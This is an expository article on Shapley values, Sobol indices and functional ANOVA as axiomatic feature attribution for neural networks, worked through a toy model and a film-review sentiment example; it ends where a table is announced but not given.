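# Shapley values and Sobol indices as axiomatic attribution for neural networks

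## Attribution as dividing a total among features

Feature attribution divides a quantity that a model produces, such as one prediction or the spread of all its predictions, among its input features. A feature is whatever unit receives credit, such as a column of a table, a patch of pixels, or a token of text. Shapley values come from game theory, and Sobol indices come from the study of computer simulations. The Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies a short list of axioms, while Sobol indices rest on a unique way of breaking a function into pieces. People apply both to neural networks, whose formulas can be written out but are very hard to interpret.

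*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example using a sentiment model for film reviews. The model scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of about 0.81, against a baseline of about 0.54. Together, the words raised the score by about 0.28, and the attribution problem is to decide how much of that 0.28 to assign to each word.

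Two obvious ways to measure a word's contribution can give different results. One is to show the model only that word and measure how far the score moves from the baseline. The other is to delete the word from the full sentence and measure how far the score falls. For "but", the first gives a negative number and the second a positive one. Both results are valid, because a word's contribution depends on which other words are present. On its own, "but" suggests a complaint, while between "bad" and "enjoyable" it marks a turn from criticism to praise. Fumagalli and colleagues found strong positive interactions between "but" and each of those two words. In general, neither method produces numbers that add up to 0.28.

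### Two traditions

Game theorists had met this difficulty with people in place of words. In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) sought to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player. In his cooperative games, any group of players can form, each group earns some amount, and a player's usefulness depends on who else has joined. He showed that three axioms determine the value uniquely. He also listed the assumptions he had inherited from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games. One was that a table of what every group earns represents the game adequately. This matters for neural networks because anyone who computes a Shapley value for a network accepts that such a table holds everything relevant about it.

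Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and later Datta and colleagues, approximated Shapley values to explain single predictions of machine learning models (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*). Industry adopted the version Lundberg and Lee released in 2017 with a software library, which they called SHAP.

The second tradition starts in 1948 with Wassily Hoeffding's study of U-statistics, which average a symmetric function over all the subsets of a given size in a sample. The Hoeffding decomposition, as described in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry of that name, splits such a statistic into uncorrelated pieces that involve one observation, two observations and so on, which makes its variance easy to calculate. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, which appeared in English in 1993, proved a similar decomposition for integrable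 functions and added a Monte Carlo algorithm for measuring how sensitive a function is to any group of its variables. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, described the indices as "more or less evident" and the algorithm as the breakthrough, because it needs only values of the function. For the same reason, the method can be applied to a network that one can run but not interpret.

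Statisticians call the decomposition functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. It entered machine learning partly through models designed to be additive. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) list the stages in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*: generalized additive models keep only the one-feature pieces, later variants add pieces for selected pairs of features, and Neural Additive Models fit the pieces with neural networks.

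Art Owen connected the two traditions in 2014 by proposing the Shapley value as a measure of importance in sensitivity analysis. Rabitti and Borgonovo credit him with this in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, and *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* introduced the name "Shapley effect". The two traditions had developed under different constraints. Herren and colleagues point out that sensitivity analysts typically have a physics or engineering model that is slow to run and has few inputs, whereas a machine-learning model is fast to run and may have thousands of features.

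### Games and dividends

To turn a network into a game, we fix an input x (one whole example) and let its features be the players. A coalition S is a set of features that the user treats as present, treating the rest as absent. A game v, also called the value function, assigns a number to every coalition. The total to divide is v(all features) − v(no features), which is 0.28 in the film review.

A network needs a value for every input, so absent features must be replaced with fixed reference values, random values drawn independently of the present features, or random values conditioned on them. The choice can greatly change the attributions, but the definitions below apply to all three.

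The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S with i) − v(S). If each of the eight words in the review is a feature, "but" has 2⁷ = 128 marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the other seven words. The two recipes above each use one of these, either the contribution to the empty coalition or the contribution to the coalition of all seven other words. The Shapley value is a weighted average of all 128.

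There is another way to cut up the same table of numbers. The dividend of a coalition, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced, is the part of its value that no smaller coalition inside it has already produced:

m(S) = v(S) − the sum of m(T) over every coalition T strictly inside S

The recursion starts with m(∅) = v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition. For a single feature it gives m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair it gives

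m({i,j}) = v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

and larger coalitions follow the same alternating pattern of signs. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) applies dividends to the output of a deep network and interprets each as the additional benefit from a set of input variables acting together, beyond what they bring alone or in smaller groups. Dividends can be negative, as when two features carry the same information and the second adds little. By construction, the dividends of all the coalitions inside S add up to v(S), and no other assignment of numbers to coalitions has this property for every S.

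### Functional ANOVA and the running example

Functional ANOVA does to a whole function what the dividend does to a table of numbers. For a model f and a coalition S, hold the features in S at their values and average f over the absent ones. Call the result F_S(x); it depends only on the features in S. Then subtract everything that smaller coalitions already account for:

f_S(x) = F_S(x) − the sum of f_T(x) over every T strictly inside S

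The function f is the sum of 2ᵈ functions f_S, called components, one for each set S of the d features.

A small example will serve from here on. Take three independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and the model

f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃

Each feature averages to zero, and so does any product of different features, because they are independent. The average prediction with no feature present is therefore 0, which is the constant component. When only x₁ is present, the other terms average to zero, leaving 2x₁. When only x₂ is present, 2x₁ averages to zero, and so does 2x₂x₃ because x₃ is equally often −1 and +1, leaving x₂. When only x₃ is present, the average is 0, because x₃ appears only in its product with x₂. When x₂ and x₃ are both present, the average is x₂ + 2x₂x₃, and subtracting the component x₂ leaves 2x₂x₃. The table shows all eight coalitions, with the values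 at x = (1, 1, 1) on the right.

| Features present | Average F_S(x) | Component f_S(x) | v(S) at (1, 1, 1) | Dividend at (1, 1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2x₁ | 2x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | x₂ | x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 2x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 2x₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | x₂ + 2x₂x₃ | 2x₂x₃ | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃ | 0 | 5 | 0 |

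The nonzero components are 2x₁, x₂ and 2x₂x₃, which are the terms of the formula, but the components and terms do not match in general. Suppose x₃ were +1 three times out of four, so that its mean was 1/2. Averaging over x₃ would then turn 2x₂x₃ into x₂, so the component of feature 2 would become 2x₂ and the interaction would shrink to 2x₂x₃ − x₂. The components would change even though the model did not, because they depend on both the model and the input distribution.

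The same function can also be written as f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₂(x₃ − 1), which assigns 3x₂ to feature 2. Sobol′ rules out this decomposition by requiring every component except the constant to average to zero over each of its own features. The interaction term 2x₂(x₃ − 1) fails this requirement because its average over x₃ is −2x₂, which is an effect of feature 2 alone. When the features are independent, the requirement makes the decomposition unique and its components uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

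### The same pieces in both traditions

In the table, evaluating the component column at (1, 1, 1) gives the dividend column. Dividends and components match in this way for every model and every input x. Define the local game at x by v(S) = F_S(x), the average prediction when the features in S keep their values. For the empty coalition, the dividend and the component both equal the overall average. Now suppose the two agree for every proper subset of S. The dividend of S is v(S) minus the dividends of those subsets, and the component of S at x is F_S(x) minus their components at x, so the two agree for S as well. Fumagalli and colleagues state this as a corollary and remark that it follows directly from the definitions, since both are instances of Möbius inversion, a general theorem that Gian-Carlo Rota published in 1964.

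This result means that someone who has computed the components has already done most of the work of computing a Shapley value. The Shapley value splits each dividend at x equally among the features in the coalition. This also works without a probability distribution. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) proves it for a decomposition around a fixed reference point, and notes that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had a proof in 2010. Sobol's method keeps the components as functions and measures how much each one varies over all inputs. It either leaves the variance of an interaction with the interaction or counts it in full for every feature involved. In the running example, both approaches assign 2x₁ to x₁ and differ only in how they treat 2x₂x₃.

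When features are dependent, the identity still holds if the components come from averaging and subtracting, as above, but the components are no longer uncorrelated. Giles Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA of 2007 instead requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its features. Ferrere and colleagues define a game from these components by setting v(S) to the sum of the components whose features all belong to S, which makes the components dividends by construction. This game is guaranteed to match the one that averages predictions over the absent features only when the features are independent, so with dependent features there is more than one candidate for the Shapley value of a prediction.

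### One input or many, and which total

A local attribution concerns one input, and a global attribution concerns the model's behaviour over a distribution of inputs. Sobol′ drew a similar distinction for simulations, between the derivative of the output at one chosen point and the study of the function over its whole domain. Averaging local attributions does not give a satisfactory global one, because positive and negative values cancel. For example, the interaction 2x₂x₃ equals +2 at (1, 1, 1) and −2 at (1, 1, −1), and it averages to zero over all inputs, as every component other than the constant must when features are independent. A global attribution therefore has to measure the size of an effect regardless of its sign, or divide a different total.

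Three totals are in common use, and Fumagalli and colleagues define a game for each. The first is local and is the prediction at one input minus the average prediction, which is 5 at the input (1, 1, 1) in the running example. The second is global and is the variance of the output, which is 9 in the same example. The third is how much the model's expected loss falls when the model is given its features, and it depends on the true labels as well as on the model.

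Attributing variance and attributing loss can give quite different results. Suppose the true labels in the example follow 2x₁ + x₂, so that the network has learned an interaction that does not exist. The mean squared error is 5 with no features present and 4 with all three, so the total to divide is only 1. Features 1 and 2 alone would bring the error to zero, and adding feature 3 raises it to 4. An attribution of variance credits feature 3 for moving the output, while an attribution of loss counts the added error against it. Both are correct, but the attribution of loss is a poor guide for a user who wants to know which features the model relies on.

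Such interactions also occur outside toy examples. In a tree-based model that Fumagalli and colleagues trained on California house prices, median income explained almost none of the output variance by itself but a good deal through interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude.

A user therefore has to decide, roughly in this order, which total to divide, for one input or for many; whether to assign credit to single features, groups or interactions; what it means for a feature to be absent; and how much of each interaction to include in a feature's score. The user needs all four choices to define the number to estimate, and still has to judge whether that number answers the original question.

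## What the Shapley axioms guarantee when a prediction is divided

Once a user has fixed an input x and a way to fill in absent features, the game v is a table of 2ᵈ numbers. An attribution rule is any recipe that turns every such table into d numbers. Write N for the set of all features and φᵢ(v) for the number that the rule gives to feature i. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. (Shapley's own list had three, because one of his covers both efficiency and the null player.)

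### The four axioms

Efficiency fixes the sum of the attributions:

φ₁(v) + … + φ_d(v) = v(N) − v(∅)

Efficiency rules out both of the obvious recipes from the film review. In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃, the total at (1, 1, 1) is 5. Showing the model each feature alone gives 2, 1 and 0, which add up to only 3 because this misses the interaction between features 2 and 3. Deleting each feature from the full input gives 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 7 because this counts the interaction twice. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) treat efficiency as part of framing the problem, because the user set out to divide the whole difference and the shares therefore have to add up to it.

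Symmetry requires that if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). A rule violates symmetry if it depends on the order of the columns in a table or favours features the user already thinks important.

Under the null-player axiom, φᵢ(v) = 0 if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i. This rules out dividing the total equally among all features, as well as blurring a heat map so that neighbouring pixels that contributed nothing receive credit. The axiom applies to the table v, so whether a feature that the network ignores counts as a null player depends on how the user fills in absent features.

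Linearity says that for any two games v and w and any numbers a and b,

φᵢ(a·v + b·w) = a·φᵢ(v) + b·φᵢ(w)

The linearity axiom excludes rescaling attributions by a factor that depends on the game, such as dividing every heat map by its own largest value. It is probably the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution forces a linear description onto a function, so it should at least preserve the linear structure the function already has.

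### One formula in three forms

The usual way to write the Shapley value is as a weighted sum of marginal contributions:

φᵢ(v) = the sum, over every S without i, of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The weights look arbitrary until one reads them as probabilities. Put the d features in a random order and let them join one at a time. There are d! orders. In |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of them, the features that come before i are exactly those in S, since the members of S can arrive in any order among themselves and so can the features after i. So the Shapley value is also the average, over all orderings, of what feature i adds when it arrives.

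Each size of S from 0 to d − 1 has total weight 1/d, split equally among the coalitions of that size. For "but" in the eight-word review, the empty coalition and the coalition of all seven other words each have weight 1/8, while each of the 35 coalitions of three words has weight 1/280. The two obvious recipes use the two most heavily weighted of the 128 marginal contributions, but these have only a quarter of the total weight.

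The third form is the equal split of dividends described earlier:

φᵢ(v) = the sum of m(S) / |S| over every S that contains i

Splitting each dividend m(S) equally among the members of S gives the same result as averaging over orderings. As features are added one at a time, m(S) enters the running total when the last member of S is added, and that feature is credited with all of it. In a random ordering every member of S is equally likely to be last, so each is credited with m(S)/|S| on average.

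The dividend form is the quickest by hand. At (1, 1, 1) the running example's nonzero dividends are 2 for {1}, 1 for {2} and 2 for {2, 3}. Halving the last one gives

φ₁ = 2, φ₂ = 1 + 1 = 2, φ₃ = 1

which add up to 5. The marginal contributions of feature 3 give the same answer. It adds 0 to the empty coalition and to {1}, and it adds 2 to {2} and to {1, 2}. With three features the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so φ₃ = 2/6 + 2/3 = 1.

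At (1, 1, −1) the interaction 2x₂x₃ equals −2 and the other terms are unchanged. The Shapley values become 2, 0 and −1, which sum to 1. Feature 2 adds 1 when feature 3 is absent and −1 when feature 3 is present, and these effects average to zero. A feature can therefore have a Shapley value of zero without being a null player.

Linearity also lets us break an attribution down by reference input. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, start from a game that fills in absent features with values from randomly drawn reference inputs. This game is the average of simpler games that each use a single reference input, so its Shapley values are the averages of theirs. For example, φ₃ = 1 at (1, 1, 1) is an average over three kinds of reference. If the reference has x₃ = 1, feature 3 gets 0, because swapping in the reference value changes nothing. If it has x₂ = 1 and x₃ = −1, feature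 3 gets 4. If it has x₂ = x₃ = −1, feature 3 gets 0, because it adds −4 if it joins before feature 2 and +4 if it joins after. The attribution of 1 is therefore the average of 4 for a quarter of the references and 0 for the rest.

The spread can be much wider in a real model. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of a tree-based model of hourly bike rentals, whose predictions ranged from roughly 0 to 600. The hour of the day received an average attribution of 3, which made it look irrelevant. When they clustered the references, the hour received −247 against a cluster with high predictions and +140 against a cluster with low ones.

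### Why no other rule satisfies all four axioms

The proof breaks the game into games simple enough that the axioms allow only one way to divide the value of each. For any nonempty set T of features, the unanimity game u_T gives a coalition S the value 1 if S contains all of T, and 0 otherwise.

First, every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, apart from the constant v(∅). The dividends of the coalitions inside S add up to v(S), which is the same as saying

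v = v(∅) + the sum of m(T)·u_T over every nonempty T

because u_T(S) equals 1 exactly when T lies inside S. At (1, 1, 1), the running example is 2u_{1} + u_{2} + 2u_{2,3}. The constant plays no part in what follows: in a constant game every feature is a null player and receives 0.

Three of the axioms determine how a single piece c·u_T is divided, where c is any number. A feature outside T never changes the value, so it is a null player and receives 0. Any two features in T are interchangeable, so they receive the same amount by symmetry. The amounts add up to c by efficiency, so each feature in T receives c/|T|.

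By linearity, feature i's attribution is the sum of m(T)/|T| over every set T that contains i, which is the dividend form of the Shapley value. Since the four axioms force this formula, at most one rule satisfies them.

The Shapley value satisfies the axioms, which is easy to check when it is written as an average over orderings. In any ordering, the sum of the marginal contributions telescopes to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages have the same sum. A null player adds nothing in any ordering, so its average is zero. If i and j are interchangeable, swapping them matches every ordering with another in which j adds what i added before, so their averages are equal. Each marginal contribution is linear in v, so the average is too.

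The proof applies the axioms to unanimity games, which the user's network may never produce. The theorem is about a rule for a whole class of games, and it can fail on a smaller class. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, mentions that Shapley's axioms single out one rule for monotone games, where adding a player never lowers the value, but not for strictly monotone ones, where adding a player always raises it. A strictly monotone game has no null players, so the null-player axiom never applies, and an equal split satisfies the other three.

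*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) extends the theorem to models. Given any table of 2ᵈ numbers, it defines a function that returns each number at the corresponding masked input and 0 everywhere else. If the masked inputs all differ, this function is a model whose game is that table. A method that has to work for every model therefore has to work for every game, so the theorem applies. Someone explaining a single network cannot derive the Shapley value from that network alone.

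### Dropping one axiom at a time

None of the four axioms follows from the other three, and one small model is enough to show this. Let g(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, with an unused fourth feature. Let every feature equal 1, and replace absent features with 0. The total is 2, and the only nonzero dividends are those of {1} and {1, 2, 3}, which both equal 1.

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
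| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | none | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed ordering 1, 2, 3, 4 | symmetry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Banzhaf value | efficiency | 5/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 7/4 |
| Equal split among all features | null player | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Equal split among non-null features | linearity | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |

The fixed ordering adds features one at a time in a chosen order and credits each with the change it makes to the prediction. The credit for each interaction therefore goes entirely to whichever of its features is added last, so x₃ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0 even though they have identical roles in the formula. Reversing the order would move that credit to x₁.

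An equal split among non-null features violates additivity. Applied to x₁ alone, it gives everything to feature 1, and applied to x₁x₂x₃ alone, it gives 1/3 to each of the first three features. These results add up to 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which is the Shapley value of x₁ + x₁x₂x₃. Applied directly to that sum, however, the equal split gives each of the three features 2/3.

The Banzhaf value is the main alternative to the Shapley value. It averages feature i's marginal contributions over all 2ᵈ⁻¹ coalitions of the other features with equal weight, which is equivalent to including each other feature independently with probability 1/2. A dividend m(S) counts towards feature i only if the other |S| − 1 members of S are all present, so feature i receives m(S)/2^(|S|−1) from it. For a pair, this is half the dividend, the same as under the Shapley value, and the two rules agree in the running example.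 They differ on dividends of three or more features. For x₁x₂x₃ at all ones with baseline zero, the Banzhaf value gives each feature 1/4, while the Shapley value gives each 1/3.

The shortfall grows quickly as more features are multiplied together. For a product of ten features, the Banzhaf values add up to 10/512, about 2% of the total. The values can also add up to more than the total. If a model returns 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature changes the output in half of the coalitions of the other two, so the values add up to 1.5. Rescaling them to the right sum restores efficiency but breaks linearity. In the table's example, rescaling turns 5/4, 1/4 and 1/4 into about 1.43, 0.29 and 0.29, but rescaling the values for x₁ and x₁x₂x₃ separately and then adding them gives about 1.33, 0.33 and 0.33.

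The fixed ordering and the Banzhaf value are both probabilistic values, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines as weighted averages of a feature's marginal contributions. The weights are nonnegative, sum to 1 and may differ from feature to feature. Probabilistic values need not satisfy efficiency or symmetry. If the weights depend only on the size of the coalition, the rule is a semivalue. The Banzhaf value is a semivalue, and so are the two recipes from the film review, one of which puts all the weight on the empty coalition and the other on the largest. Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom, so by the uniqueness theorem the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

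Efficiency matters when the attributions have to account for a prediction, because a rule whose attributions add up to 2% of it is hard to use for that purpose. If the user only wants a ranking, efficiency helps very little, and the important difference between semivalues is how much weight they give to each coalition.

### Young's theorem, and a mistake about symmetry

Linearity is an odd requirement for explaining one prediction, because it concerns sums of games. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young characterised the Shapley value without it. He used a condition called strong monotonicity, which requires that φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w) whenever feature i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

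A weaker condition, marginality, is enough. It requires a feature's attribution to depend only on its own marginal contributions, so φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(w) whenever feature i's marginal contributions in v and w are equal. The null-player axiom then follows from marginality, symmetry and efficiency. A null player has the same marginal contributions as in the game that is zero everywhere, and in that game symmetry and efficiency give every feature 0.

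Pintér's proof changes the given game step by step into a completely symmetric one. Each step leaves the marginal contributions of one chosen feature unchanged. The table below shows the method for feature 2 of the running example at (1, 1, 1). Each row gives the values of the seven nonempty coalitions.

| Game | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
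| v, the running example | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| w | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In z all three features are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 2. Feature 3 has the same marginal contributions in w as in z (0 alone, 2 after either of the others, 4 after both), so by marginality it gets 2 in w as well. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable in w, so they split the remaining 4 equally and get 2 each. Feature 2 has the same marginal contributions in v as in w (1 without feature 3, 3 with it), so it also gets 2 in v. This is its Shapley value, and we derived it without adding two games together.

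Game theorists defend strong monotonicity partly because it deters individual players from underperforming on purpose, as *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) explains. This defence does not carry over to networks, because input features such as pixels cannot choose to underperform. The condition still applies when comparing models. If an update to a network leaves a feature contributing at least as much as before in every context, the feature's attribution should not fall.

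In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this version of the theory, using three properties. Local accuracy is efficiency, and consistency is strong monotonicity stated for two models. Missingness requires that a feature already missing from the input receive 0. This differs from the null-player axiom and places no constraint when every feature is present. Lundberg and Lee claimed that these three properties determine the Shapley value. According to van Batenburg, they omitted symmetry because they believed that consistency implies it.

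The three SHAP properties do not imply symmetry, as a small counterexample by van Batenburg shows. It has two features, with v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 3. The attribution rule removes feature 1 first and credits it with the drop, 3 − 1 = 2, then removes feature 2 and credits it with the remaining drop, 1. The features are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each 1.5, but this rule treats them differently. It still has all three properties: the drops add up to the total, missing features get 0 by construction, and each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when all of the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Lundberg and Lee's argument fails where it swaps two features and assumes that the result still holds, because that step already uses symmetry.

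The repaired theorem lists local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency, with the last two applying only to features present in the input. Van Batenburg needs this restriction because symmetry over all features contradicts missingness. If a missing feature were interchangeable with a present one, missingness would set the missing feature's attribution to 0, and symmetry would then force the present feature's attribution to 0 as well.

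The three-property version still appears, for example as a theorem in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025). The mistake does not change any exact SHAP value, because the formula averages over all orderings and is therefore symmetric. But the properties on Lundberg and Lee's list do not rule out adding features in a fixed order, perhaps because one causes another, so an objection to that practice has to appeal to symmetry directly.

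### Logits or probabilities

So far the network has returned one number. A classifier usually computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, and softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The axioms apply to either logits or probabilities, but the resulting attributions differ. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the logit of one class as the quantity to explain, which is a common convention but not one the axioms require.

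To see the difference, suppose the running example f(x) is the logit of a two-class network, so that the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). At (1, 1, 1) the logit is 5 and the probability is 0.993. Over all eight inputs, the logit averages 0 and the probability averages 0.5. On the logit scale, features 1 and 2 have equal Shapley values. Feature 1 always adds 2, while feature 2 adds 1 when feature 3 is absent and 3 when it is present, which averages to 2.

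When the model's output is a probability averaged over the absent features, feature 1 adds 0.236 if feature 3 is absent and 0.131 if feature 3 is present. Feature 2 adds 0.126 if feature 3 is absent and 0.362 if feature 3 is present.

| Scale | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.184 | 0.244 | 0.066 | 0.493 |

(The last row's entries are rounded.) The tie is gone, and feature 3 has dropped from half of feature 1's share to about a third. Both rows are exact Shapley values for the same network at the same input. The curve that turns logits into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so it creates interactions between features that the logit did not have, generally even when the logit is purely additive.

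When networks are combined by averaging their logits, linearity also guarantees that their attributions average on the logit scale, but not on the probability scale. Suppose two networks have logits 6a and 2b, with a = b = 1 and baseline zero, so the combined network's logit is 3a + b. On the logit scale, the separate attributions are (6, 0) and (0, 2), and their average, (3, 1), is the combined network's attribution. On the probability scale, the separate attributions average to about 0.25 for a and 0.19 for b, while the combined network's are 0.35 and 0.13, because the softmax applied after averaging is not linear. If an ensemble averages probabilities instead, linearity guarantees that the attributions average only on the probability scale.

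With three or more classes, a logit's attributions are also ambiguous. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it adds that function's attributions to those of each logit. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every input can therefore have different attributions for "the logit of class 3". The difference between two logits does not have this ambiguity, because the added function cancels. Its attributions are also easier to interpret, since they show what pushed the network towards one class rather than the other.

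An attribution is incomplete unless it states its scale, and the right scale depends on how the attribution will be used. Probability suits a user who acts on the probability, for example by applying a threshold. Logits are better for adding up evidence when the user doesn't want a contribution to shrink merely because the network was already confident.

### Several outputs at once

A network with several outputs gives each coalition a vector of numbers, and in practice people compute SHAP values for each output separately. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that applying the ordinary Shapley value to each output on its own is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms when they are stated for vectors. Efficiency, for example, then requires the features' attribution vectors to add up to the whole output vector minus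 its baseline. Any rule that shares information between outputs, moving some credit from one output to a related one, therefore violates at least one of the axioms.

This follows from the argument with unanimity games, almost unchanged, when c in c·u_T is a vector instead of a number. Features outside T receive the zero vector, and features in T receive equal vectors that add up to c, so each feature in T receives c/|T|. This step moves no amount from one coordinate to another, and linearity extends the result to every game. The theorem is therefore a short corollary of the classical one, though Biccari and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody in the multi-output literature had made it explicit.

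A joint explanation is still possible if we relax an axiom, for instance by requiring only that some weighted combination of the outputs add up correctly. We can also combine the outputs into a single number first and attribute that number. If the combination is linear, such as a difference of two logits, the result is the same combination of the separate attributions. A nonlinear combination, such as the length of the output vector, defines a new game and needs its own calculation.

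When each class probability is attributed separately, a feature's attributions across the classes still add up to zero. This follows from linearity, because the class probabilities always add up to 1 and the attributions of a constant are all zero. For example, if a pixel's attribution for "cat" is 0.2, its attributions for the other classes must add up to -0.2.

Biccari and colleagues also prove a stability bound, which holds for a single output too. If two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on the background distribution, their Shapley values differ by at most 2ε, because each value is a weighted average of differences between two entries of the table, and each entry differs between the networks by at most ε. The proof covers the game that conditions on the present features. A game that mixes values from different inputs can evaluate the networks on combinations outside that distribution,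 where their outputs may differ by more than ε.

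## How Sobol indices and Shapley effects divide a variance among independent features

The attributions so far divide a single prediction. To find out which features a network relies on across many inputs, a user can instead divide the variance of its output, which measures how widely the predictions spread around their average. When the features are independent, functional ANOVA splits this variance into terms that sum to it exactly. Sobol indices and Shapley effects use the same terms and differ only in how they assign them to features. Everything below assumes independent features and an output with finite variance, unless stated otherwise.

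### Why the component variances add up

F_S(x) is the average prediction when the features in S keep their values. Sobol' required every component f_S except the constant to average to zero over each of its own features. Da Veiga (2021) states the consequences as a single theorem in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, and each part has a short proof.

The components do meet Sobol's requirement. Without the recursion that defined them earlier, they are

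f_S(x) = the sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F_T(x) over every T inside S

For any feature i in S, we can pair each set T that lacks i with T ∪ {i}. The two terms in a pair have opposite signs. Because the features are independent, averaging F_{T∪{i}} over feature i gives F_T, so every pair cancels.

The components f_S are the only functions that meet the requirement. Suppose f is also the sum of functions g_S, each of which depends only on the features in S and averages to zero over each of them. If we fix the features in S and average f over the rest, every g_T that involves a feature outside S averages to zero, so F_S is the sum of the g_T with T contained in S. F_S is also the sum of the f_T with T contained in S. Solving for the components one at a time, starting with the smallest sets, therefore gives g_S = f_S for every S.

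Different components are also uncorrelated. If S and T differ, one of them, say S, contains a feature i that the other lacks. If we first average the product f_S·f_T over feature i, keeping all other features fixed, f_T stays constant and f_S averages to zero, so the product averages to zero.

Write σ²(S) for the variance of f_S. Since the variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances,

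Var(f) = the sum of σ²(S) over every nonempty S

In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃ with features equal to ±1, the components have variances 4, 1 and 4, which add up to 9. Each component is a coefficient times a product of features, and its variance is the coefficient squared. Grabisch and Labreuche similarly prove that the Sobol indices of a game's multilinear extension are squared Fourier coefficients.

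Sobol's requirement makes the decomposition unique by determining which part of f belongs to each component. It involves no notion of fairness, unlike the Shapley axioms, which single out one way to share a total among players. Replacing Sobol's requirement with another can give a different decomposition that is also unique. For example, we could require each component to be zero whenever one of its features equals a baseline value. With the baseline (0, 0, 1), this gives f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₂(x₃ − 1), which Sobol's requirement ruled out earlier. These components have variances 4, 9 and 8, which add up to 21 although the variance of f is 9, because the last two have a covariance of −6. We prefer Sobol's requirement here because it makes the components' variances add up to the variance of f.

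The variance decomposition also gives the smallest mean squared error that a model without interactions can achieve. In the running example, the best such model is 2x₁ + x₂, and its error is 4, the variance of the omitted interaction. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses this property to describe what an additive model learns when its inputs are independent.

### First-order, closed and total indices

The first-order index of feature i is σ²({i})/Var(f), the share of the variance that comes from feature i alone. It is also the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if we learned the value of feature i.

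The closed index of a set S is the sum of σ²(T) over every subset T of S, divided by Var(f). This sum equals the variance of F_S, the best prediction of f from the features in S, so the index is the share of Var(f) that this prediction explains.

The total index of S is the sum of the variance shares of all components that involve at least one feature in S. The remaining components involve only features outside S, so the total index equals 1 minus the closed index of those features. For a single feature, it is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when we know all the other features.

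The superset measure, which Giles Hooker used in 2004, adds up σ²(T) over every T that contains S. For a single feature, this is the numerator of the total index. For a pair, it is the sum of the variances of every interaction that involves both features.

The table gives these sums for the running example before dividing by 9.

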